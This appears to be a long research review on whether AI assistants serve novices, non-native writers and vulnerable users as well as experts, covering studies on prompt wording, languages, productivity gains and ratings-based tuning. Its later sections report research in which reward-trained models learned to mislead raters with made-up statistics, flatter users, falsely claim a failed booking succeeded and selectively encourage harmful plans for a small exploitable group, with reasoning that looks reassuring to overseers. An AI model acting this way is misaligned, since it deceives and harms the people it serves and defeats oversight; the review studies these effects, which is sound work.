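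Wording tests use no labels. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) started with real requests for writing help that people had typed in Chinese. A model translated each request into English several times, at different levels of skill. The researchers set content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) separately, each from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English prompts. The researchers gave a sample of 5,000 to 34 open models, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

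Prompts with weak content, organization or vocabulary tended to get answers that were weak in the same respects, though the models didn't reproduce spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Someone who wants help with a job application because her English is poor might therefore get a letter that is spelled correctly but badly organized.

Each one-level improvement in an aspect of the prompt raised the overall quality of the answer by between 0.04 and 0.14 points. There are three steps from the lowest level to the highest, so a single aspect was worth 0.12 to 0.42 points. Zhou and colleagues discuss the effects of four aspects, of which content and mechanics mattered most. If one of the four is at the bottom of the range and another at the top, their sum must lie between 0.26 and 0.46 points per step. If the effects simply add up, then

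gap between weakest and strongest prompts = 3 × (0.26 to 0.46) = about 0.8 to 1.4 points

By comparison, making a model ten times larger improved its answers by about 0.21 points. The gap for people who write very poorly in every respect is large for a five-point scale, but there are few such people. For someone one level below a fluent writer on all four aspects, the same sum gives a gap of 0.26 to 0.46 points.

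Part of the gap may come from missing information. The instructions to the translating model described the lowest level of content as ideas that were vague, off-topic or insufficient to evaluate. The judge saw a full translation of the original request, so a model could lose points for ignoring a detail that its prompt never mentioned. People who checked 100 translations gave them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so this probably didn't happen often, but even small omissions could matter when the effects are a few hundredths of a point.

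When the team compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, those with better content, vocabulary and mechanics still tended to get better answers. Organization made almost no difference, and requests with better grammar tended to get slightly worse answers. It therefore seems unlikely that the models simply penalize writers who sound foreign.

The user gets a worse answer either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If her prompt lacks a detail, the assistant could ask for it, unless training on thumbs-up ratings has discouraged such questions. Zhou and colleagues tested only the first reply, so their figures leave out anything users fix later. They point out that fixing an answer takes time and extra messages that a fluent writer doesn't need.

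The AI judge is another source of doubt. Its scores correlated at 0.55 with the average of two people's scores on 100 answers. Averaging over thousands of answers removes most of the random error but not consistent errors. A judge that favours polish, as the one in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study did, could overstate a gap in style and miss a gap in substance.

### Medical questions in everyday words

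In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguished plain language from missing information, which the readability formulas couldn't do. They wrote English and Chinese versions of 60 low-risk medical questions, such as those about the HPV vaccine or osteoporosis. Some versions used accurate medical terms and a clear structure, while others expressed the same need in less technical, less organized language. The wording was also either formal or colloquial. They introduced each question in several ways, which brought the total to 4,320 prompts.

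Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the questions. An AI judge compared each answer with a checklist of what it should contain and scored it from 1 to 5, where a higher score meant more information was missing. The judge didn't penalize answers for plain wording.

The models almost never refused or gave disclaimers instead of answers, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But all five models left out more information when the question was less technical. The score for missing information was 0.117 points worse on average, and the answers gave somewhat less guidance on what to do next. The problem was the absence of medical vocabulary and structure in the questions, since colloquial wording had no clear effect on how much information was missing.

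This loss is consistent but small. The gap between the best and worst of the five models was nearly seven times as large, at 0.79 points, so a patient with little medical knowledge would gain more from switching to a better model than from learning to write like a doctor. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the missing information affected anyone's understanding or decisions.

The effect may also partly reflect what people asked for. One of the original questions was about how osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone, become active after menopause. Someone who uses that word probably wants to know the mechanism, while someone who asks why her bones are getting thinner may mainly want to know what to do. An answer that doesn't mention the cells could suit the second person better, even though it scores lower on the checklist.

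Xu and colleagues cite Gourabathina and others (2025) as evidence that people from different social groups can get different medical information. They also tested a fix, instructing the models to keep the medical content constant whatever the user's style and to adapt only the language. This improved Claude's average score for missing information by 0.184 points and Qwen's by 0.128, but made DeepSeek's 0.054 points worse. These are averages over all prompts, so an improvement means better answers overall, not necessarily a smaller gap between user styles. Still, Claude's improvement was larger than the average penalty for less technical wording, and the instruction required no retraining.

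### Answers in other languages

Switching languages is the most drastic change of wording, and the results vary a great deal. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked five small or medium-sized open models for advice on 20 everyday matters in six languages. An AI judge scored the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

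To check whether the judge was just worse at reading Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, which suggests that the difference was in the advice itself.

But a harder test of stronger models showed no clear gap between languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared four models on 433 questions in electrical and computer engineering, in Persian and English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2 percentage points higher in Persian, and Grok 4 scored 2.5 points higher in English. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the test could have missed a gap of less than about 5 points.

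Equal averages can hide many differences on individual questions. Each model answered 14% to 20% of the questions correctly in one language but wrongly in the other. These errors were split about equally between the two languages, so Persian speakers weren't at a consistent disadvantage. In MIRA, four of the five models gave more complete answers to Chinese questions than to English ones.

The type of question probably explains some of the contrast. Engineering is much the same everywhere, while everyday advice depends on local customs, prices and laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. An Ethiopian engineer might therefore get answers as good as an American's for work, but much worse ones when planning a wedding.

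### What causes the gaps

These studies mostly compare people by education, language, income or background, not by how often they use an assistant, so they test only part of the first argument's conclusion. Any gap they find supports the argument only if lopsided feedback caused it, and the gap could instead come from pretraining or the prompt.

Pretraining is the most likely cause when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the advantage of English to training data that comes mostly from Western sources. Giving Ethiopian users more weight in the ratings would do little by itself to fix this, because raters can reject wrong answers about Ethiopia but can't make a model produce facts it never learned. Written corrections could supply some of those facts.

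When a user leaves something out of a prompt, the prompt is the most likely cause of a worse answer. FABLE and MIRA both include cases where the weaker request may have contained less information or asked for less. A model trained on a perfectly representative sample of users could still answer a vague question vaguely.

Preference tuning is a more plausible explanation when a model has the knowledge and the question is clear, but it still answers some people worse. Claude's refusals to less educated foreigners fit this case. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that tuning may have discouraged the model from answering people it might mislead. They also suggest that annotators with little expertise reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so models learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated.

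They didn't test either suggestion, and neither supports the first argument very well. Written rules or example answers could make a model too cautious without any user feedback. And if uninformed annotators do reward false answers, the problem is that training treats their judgements as correct, as in the second argument, not that it gives those judgements too little weight.

There is better evidence that training after pretraining can change who gets good answers. Two of the models Jain and Chopra tested, Sarvam-m and Magistral, started from the same pretrained model, made by the French company Mistral. After further training, Sarvam-m, which its developer adapted for India, did better in English and Hindi, while Magistral did better in English, Chinese and Portuguese. The later training must have caused this difference. But it involved more than one method, so the comparison can't isolate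 the effect of preference tuning, which had only a small effect on the dialect gaps in Ryan and colleagues' study.

A developer could test directly whether some users get worse answers because their feedback carries less weight. It would tune two copies of one pretrained model on the same user ratings, counting every rating equally for the first copy and every person equally for the second, and then run the same profile and wording tests on both. If novices and weak writers got better answers from the second copy, their low implicit weight in the first would be at least partly to blame. None of these studies ran such a test, and outside researchers would struggle to, because the companies hold the ratings.

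## Whether novices or experts gain more from assistants

A quality gap shows who gets the better answer, not who ends up better off. A novice can get a worse answer than an expert and still benefit more, because the expert might have managed alone. A user's *gain* is

gain = what the person achieves with the assistant − what the person achieves without it

Suppose a novice and an expert each have 100 questions about tenancy law. The novice asks less precisely, so the assistant answers 70 of her questions correctly and 90 of the expert's. Without the assistant, the novice would get 30 right and the expert 85. If both copy the assistant's answers, the novice ends up with 20 fewer correct answers than the expert, but she gains 40 over working alone, while the expert gains only 5.

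An assistant can also make people do worse, as when someone drops their own good idea for a bad suggestion. Measuring the gain or loss requires knowing how people would have done without the assistant, so the best evidence comes from studies in which only some people had access to one.

### Where weaker workers gain most

The largest such study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore.

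The company introduced the tool mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The company could train only a few agents at a time, so the researchers could compare those who had access with those still waiting. Managers chose who went first, which could have favoured stronger agents, but a randomized pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results.

Access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. The researchers had ranked agents beforehand by speed, success rate and customer satisfaction. The bottom fifth solved 0.5 more problems an hour, an increase of 36%, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, and those with more than a year in the job solved no more than before.

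In the raw data, all skill groups became more productive after they got access to the assistant. If weaker agents had gained more only because workers often improve after a bad month, the strongest agents would have got worse.

The best agents' success rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly, though they came to follow the suggestions as readily as everyone else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted these agents, or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also reports evidence that AI can disrupt the way top performers work.

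The tool's developer had deliberately given extra weight to top performers' conversations in training, but those agents gained the least from the tool and lower performers gained the most. This makes sense if the tool passes on good habits, such as asking enough questions before offering a solution, to agents who lack them. It also helped that novices and experts both wanted the problem solved. Giving experts more weight might not help novices when the two groups need different answers.

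Some of the benefit seems to have remained even without the tool. During outages, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to four experiments from 2023 in which weaker performers also made most of the gains. The experiments covered professional writing, programming, law exams and management consulting.

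### Where stronger people gain more

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found the opposite among 640 small-business owners in Kenya. In 2023, the researchers randomly gave about half the owners an assistant on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4, that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners got a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used.

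The researchers surveyed the owners for about two months and combined their revenues and profits into one index. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But owners whose businesses had been below the median did about 8% worse than similar owners without the assistant, while those above the median did about 15% better. The two effects differed by 0.27 standard deviations. The benefit to stronger businesses was less certain than the harm to weaker ones. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, says only that stronger businesses "may have benefited" and reports a loss of nearly 10% for weaker ones.

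Differences in the quality of the questions or advice don't seem to explain this. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and a classifier trained on either couldn't predict which group an owner belonged to.

Weaker and stronger owners used the advice differently. Without the assistant, 39% of the weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. The assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Such changes cost money, and they lower profits if they don't bring in enough customers. Stronger owners more often chose changes that suited their particular business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts.

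Business performance is only a rough measure of knowledge, though. An owner with low profits may understand her trade well but lack the money to act on good advice. Whether someone had used ChatGPT before also made no difference, so inexperience with AI probably doesn't explain the result.

In a more recent trial, people who started out ahead again gained more. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes, chosen at random, used a Gemini tutoring feature in about half of their lessons for eight weeks in late 2025. Teachers planned and led the lessons, and pupils shared devices in pairs.

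Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more in the Gemini classes than in the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The margin of error was wide, from 0.027 to 0.488. For each standard deviation by which a pupil's starting score was higher, the effect was 0.195 larger. If that relationship is a straight line and the average pupil gained 0.258, then

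gain for a pupil one standard deviation above average = 0.258 + 0.195 = about 0.45

gain for a pupil one standard deviation below average = 0.258 − 0.195 = about 0.06

Weaker pupils probably lost nothing by using the tutor, but they fell further behind their classmates. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation, poor reading and unfamiliarity with computers held them back. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 pupils at the final test, so about 7% of those enrolled didn't take it.

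### Good medical advice that people couldn't use

People may gain nothing from an assistant even when the model can solve their problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a web search.

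| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without the models chose what to do about as well as people with them, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. On average, then, using the models made people worse at naming conditions.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so some exchanges had already failed before the person had to choose anything. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and only seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told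 one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss was larger. Even when a relevant condition had come up in the conversation, people left it out of their final answer about half the time. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

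Someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully than a participant working from a written scenario, and newer models may ask better questions. The trial also tested only members of the public, so it can't show whether experts would have gained more. But Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

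A developer might not notice the problem before release. When Bean and colleagues had another model play the patient, the results were better than with real participants and only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

### What Anthropic's usage data show

Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude cover far more conversations but provide less evidence about gains. In March, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was about 3 points between people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 after Anthropic also controlled for the model, country and type of use.

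This may mean that people get better at using Claude with practice. But early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left, as Anthropic acknowledges. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it may recognize success more easily when the user states the aim clearly.

A higher success rate also does not necessarily mean a larger gain. An experienced programmer might have finished the task without Claude, while a beginner who succeeds less often might have had no chance of finishing it alone. The figures also group people by how long ago they signed up, not by how often they use Claude.

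*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026) compared how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand users' prompts and Claude's replies. The averages for the two had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across American states, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Appel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that users' skill in writing prompts affects how useful the answers are.

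These are averages for places, so the correlation between one person's prompts and replies could be much weaker. Much of the correlation may also come from the subject, since a question about databases will usually get a more technical answer than a question about dinner, whoever asks it. Software requests and the replies to them both took an average of 13.8 years of schooling to understand, while requests for help with everyday life took 9.1 years and the replies 9.4.

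Appel and colleagues also estimated that Claude made tasks go about 9 times as fast when the prompts needed a high-school education, and about 12 times as fast when they needed a college degree. The difference looks smaller in minutes, since an hour's work would take about 7 minutes at the first rate and 5 at the second. Claude itself estimated the times with and without its help, and the comparison is between different tasks, not between novices and experts doing the same task.

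### What might reconcile the results

The studies differ in how much the user had to do. The customer support tool automatically processed the customer's messages and suggested a reply that the agent could send. The Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and which of about two dozen suggestions to follow. Bean's participants had to describe the symptoms and choose between possible conditions. Only 2.1% of Gemini's messages to the pupils in Sierra Leone gave a direct solution, while 76.4% contained guiding questions, so the pupils had to do much of the work themselves. That may be good teaching, but a pupil who can't follow the questions will get little from it.

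The other difference is whether users could recognize a good answer. Suppose a person alone would be right with probability a, and the assistant is right with probability q. When only one of them is right, the person picks the right answer with probability j, for judgement. If their mistakes are unrelated,

chance of being right with the assistant = a × q + j × [a × (1 − q) + q × (1 − a)]

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the brackets cover cases where only one is. The table applies this to invented users.

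| User and task | Right alone (a) | Assistant right (q) | Judgement (j) | Right with assistant | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, narrow task | 30% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 20 |
| Expert, narrow task | 85% | 90% | 90% | 96% | 11 |
| Novice, open-ended task | 30% | 40% | 50% | 35% | 5 |
| Expert, open-ended task | 50% | 40% | 90% | 65% | 15 |

The novice gains more on the narrow task because the assistant is much better at it than she is. She would gain even more, 40 points, by copying every answer. Similarly, the customer support agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

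On the open-ended task, the expert gains more even though the assistant is right less often than he is without it, because he can usually tell when it has found something he missed. If the novice is drawn to generic advice and picks the right answer only 30% of the time, she does 4 points worse than she would without the assistant, much like the weaker Kenyan owners. The expert would also do worse, by 5 points, if he stopped checking and his judgement fell to 50%. This could be why the best customer support agents lost some quality.

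Otis and colleagues reconcile their result with earlier ones in a similar way. They argue that earlier experiments used narrow tasks on which the AI's suggestions were mostly good or mostly bad, so choosing between them mattered less. No experiment has shown that this is the whole explanation, and the studies also differ in country, model, incentives and how they measure skill.

If people differ mainly in how well they direct and judge an assistant, training them or redesigning the product may help more than changing whose ratings count. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a controlled study in education, found that training and structured guidance narrowed the gaps between people without lowering average performance. But the pupils in Sierra Leone also had structured lessons and a trained teacher, and the stronger pupils still gained more.

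### Whether ratings favour casual users instead

If the first argument is right, tuning on ratings will favour frequent, knowledgeable users. A rival hypothesis is that most ratings come from people with casual requests, who reward quick, friendly and simple answers, so experts get worse answers.

Whether casual requests dominate depends on who sends them. In the hypothetical assistant with daily and occasional users, a daily user supplies 60 times as many ratings as an occasional one, so occasional users would supply most of the ratings only if they outnumbered daily users by more than 60 to 1. But frequent users can also have casual aims, such as companionship, so the people the first argument expects to benefit could be the ones whose ratings make answers worse for experts.

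Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of use on Anthropic's consumer site for Claude, partly because new sign-ups brought in more casual users and student holidays reduced the share of coursework. Personal conversations may also account for a larger share of ratings, but these figures don't measure ratings.

Evidence that casual ratings make answers worse is indirect. Han and colleagues measured a drop in helpfulness when hearts counted for more, which fits the hypothesis. But the helpfulness score reflected annotators' choices, so it doesn't show that experts in particular got worse answers.

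The small loss of quality among the best customer support agents does not clearly support the hypothesis, because the developer of their tool trained it mainly on company conversations and gave extra weight to top performers. Experts can therefore do slightly worse with an assistant even when its developer has favoured them in training.

None of these studies of gains varied only how the assistant was tuned. Bean and colleagues compared three models, and Google updated Gemini during the trial in Sierra Leone, but those models differ in many ways besides the feedback used to tune them. So the studies can't show whether user ratings caused novices or experts to gain more. To find out, a developer could tune one copy of a model on ratings from casual users and another on ratings from specialists, then measure what novices and experts achieve with each copy and without an assistant.

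## When users reward answers that harm them

In the second argument, the developer counts users' ratings, but some of those ratings are misleading. The argument has three premises:

1. Some users give high ratings to answers that harm them.
2. The assistant can tell from the conversation who these users are.
3. Training on ratings then teaches it to give them such answers, while it treats everyone else well.

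So tuning on satisfaction makes an assistant worse for the people who are easiest to please with a bad answer.

A newly widowed finance professor might ask an assistant whether to sell his house at once. If it tells him his instinct is right, he may press thumbs-up out of relief. He might need a year to find out that the advice was bad, and by then he is unlikely to change the rating.

Without the second premise, the argument would not be about unequal treatment. Training would still reward some harmful answers, but an assistant that couldn't tell users apart would have to give those answers to everyone, and most of them might vote the answers down.

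### Mistakes that raters can't see

The simplest reason for a misleading rating is that the user doesn't notice the answer is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes this more common. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In one task, a model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, then picked an answer and argued for it. The team trained one version with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of such arguments. A second version used a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type their own requests and choose the better of two replies. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed two very simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

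Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
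|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the first reading model was trained, people's verdicts on its answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. In the previous section's formula, training lowered people's judgement (j) without making the assistant much more accurate (q), so people who relied on it would do worse.

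Training had made the models better at arguing for wrong answers. Their arguments included more convincing made-up statistics and no longer contradicted themselves partway through. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the answers improved and misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

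The reading task made people easy to fool because three minutes is far too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (fragments of text). But Wen and colleagues point out that people who rate answers online often spend only about a minute on them. The models were also small (7 billion parameters) and are now outdated.

All the judges were experienced, and the experiment did not compare people with different levels of skill. Novices would probably accept even more wrong answers, but that is a guess. The results show that knowing a subject doesn't fully protect people from accepting wrong answers when they have little time to check.

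### Answers that take the user's side

People may also rate an answer highly because it says they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often assistants say this, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but eleven models sided with them 51% of the time, on average.

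The team then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

In the second experiment, people who talked to the supportive version ended up more convinced they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the supportive replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use the assistant again. The effects on beliefs and willingness to make amends were larger in the first experiment, while the effects on quality ratings and willingness to return were about the same.

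These results measure what people intended to do, and nobody checked who later apologized. There was no neutral version of the assistant, so some of the gap could come from the critical assistant making people doubt themselves. In the second experiment, nobody outside the conflict had judged it, so some of the people who felt more justified may have been right. The first experiment avoids that problem, but it used imaginary disputes.

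Participants were about equally likely to describe the supportive and critical assistants as objective. If users can't tell that an assistant is flattering them, asking them to rate more carefully won't help much.

Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the effects depended on age, gender, personality, attitudes to AI or experience with it. They found no trait that significantly changed the effects and concluded that anyone can be susceptible. This strengthens the first premise but weakens the conclusion about inequality. If nearly everyone rewards flattery, training will make the assistant flatter everyone without singling anyone out, much as ChatGPT did after the GPT-4o update.

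The harm could still be unequal. If an assistant wrongly takes your side in a quarrel about housework, you may end up owing someone an apology, but if it agrees that your neighbours are spying on you, it could do much more damage. The second experiment used fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people, so it can't show what happens in serious cases.

### What Claude's users rate highly

The Anthropic study whose rated conversations appeared earlier in connection with self-selection covers some serious cases. In its main part, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that any of the following is true:

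- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate
- their value judgements don't reflect their own values
- their actions don't fit their values

A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards, so the team measured *disempowerment potential*, the features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for each outcome. The rating for beliefs would be severe if the assistant confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, and the rating for actions would be severe if a user handed over decisions in many parts of life.

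Severe cases were rare. Anthropic gives these rates in its summary of the study:

| What the classifier rated as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability of the user | about 1 in 300 |

Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at these rates, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users each day. The risk also depends on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

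Claude usually didn't push people into this. Users asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", got a confident answer and accepted it. In some conversations, Claude wrote every message that a user sent to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and told the user how many hours to wait before replying.

The team used 563,612 rated conversations to check whether people liked such exchanges. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort each of beliefs, values and actions. This pattern held within every subject area, so it isn't just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

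Because the baseline is near 80%, the difference can't be more than about 20 points. Some of it may come from timing. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from about 73% in December 2024 to about 84% in October 2025, and potentially disempowering conversations became more common over the same period. Those conversations would therefore get a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for the whole period, even if users in each month rated them no better than others. Timing could account for at most 4 points of the difference, since no month's rate exceeded 83.7%.

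Sharma and colleagues add that each rating applied to a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. They also compared kinds of conversation rather than kinds of user, so the result doesn't show that vulnerable people are more likely than others to reward a harmful answer.

### Whether the rated answers did harm

A reply can have the potential for harm without causing any, and some of the examples look quite benign. In one invented conversation, a user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat something, take ten minutes off and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives nearly the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The team's grader classified the first as supporting disempowerment, though many people would prefer it, with good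 reason.

The team also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, thumbs-up ratings were still above the baseline. Some of these users had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of those beliefs. The high ratings are the best evidence for the first premise, because people who don't realize that an assistant has misled them have no reason to complain.

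Ratings were well below the baseline when users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. But the classifier identified many of these cases from expressions of regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. People who express regret in a conversation tend to rate it lower, so the low ratings don't show that people give better feedback once they see the consequences. The figures also leave out users who regretted the advice later and never returned.

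Developers don't have to train directly on thumbs ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 conversations in which a bad reply could disempower the user, then kept the 360 most likely to produce such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The team then checked what happened when the reward model chose the best reply from larger and larger samples.

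When the reward model had more replies to choose from, the share of disempowering replies it picked stayed about the same. That share should have risen if the model favoured such replies and fallen if it penalized them. The grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies that seemed alike. Still, the test suggests that this reward model neither favours such answers, as users appear to, nor does much to discourage them.

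### Why a small group can be enough

Suppose 2% of an assistant's users reward harmful answers and punish good ones, while the other 98% do the opposite. If everyone must get the same answer, the ratings strongly favor the good one. But a language model can respond differently to different people. This ability helped minorities in the first argument, but here it removes the protection that the majority's ratings would otherwise give them.

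The assistant doesn't need to identify these users perfectly. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 users, 200 reward harmful answers. A cue, such as a remark that only the chatbot understands them, appears in the conversations of 180 of those 200 users and 98 of the others. The table shows the thumbs ratings each policy would get if every user rated one answer.

| Who gets the harmful answer | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
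|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9,800 | 200 |
| Everybody | 200 | 9,800 |
| Only users who give the cue | 9,882 | 118 |

Training on ratings favours the last policy, even though 98 people who wanted a good answer now get a harmful one. The developer would see satisfaction rise from 98% to almost 99%. This result depends on the cue being rare among other users. If more than 180 of them (about 1.8%) gave the cue, training would favour the good answer again.

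Whether real conversations contain such cues depends on what the assistant has to detect. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 guessed people's education from a single conversation no better than chance. A crisis is easier to spot because people in one often describe it. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of Claude's ratings of their categories were within one level of human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, but it suggests a model can often recognize vulnerability from what a user writes.

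An assistant that recognizes vulnerable users may still be unable to tell which of them will reward a harmful answer. Many grieving or frightened people want honest advice and would give a thumbs-down to empty reassurance. The second premise holds only if the assistant can find a cue that separates them from people who want to hear that they are right, and no study of real users has shown how well an assistant can do this.

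### Training on simulated thumbs

An experiment can show whether training finds such cues when they exist. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe.

In each round, the assistant talked to users played by other language models, which also rated its replies. The team took the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and updated the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky optimization. This method makes answers labelled good more likely and answers labelled bad less likely, so it can learn from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between pairs. The team repeated the process with the updated assistant until ratings stopped improving.

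The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a therapist-like chatbot | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool is broken | Not hearing about the error | To claim it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip |
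| Asking whether to try something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
| Asking about politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree even with extreme ones |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This is surprising because the assistant at first behaved well almost everywhere and could only find harmful replies by producing them at random.

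At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for the broken booking tool, since customers cannot see an error that the assistant hides. It is much less plausible for therapy, where many people would welcome an uncomfortable truth, so the team split the therapy users into two groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote backgrounds suggesting that some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent and made their own decisions. The gullible or dependent users rewarded encouragement, and the others rewarded sensible advice.

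Even when 2% of users were exploitable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect would disappear with a smaller share. They also gave the trained assistant two conversations that differed only in the description of the user's character, and it encouraged one user's harmful plan but not the other's.

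In another version, where 10% of users were exploitable, the team let the assistant write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of justifying what one already wants to do. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't prove that the assistant intended to manipulate anyone. But a developer who read the reasoning to check for bad intentions could easily find it reassuring.

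### Why standard tests missed it

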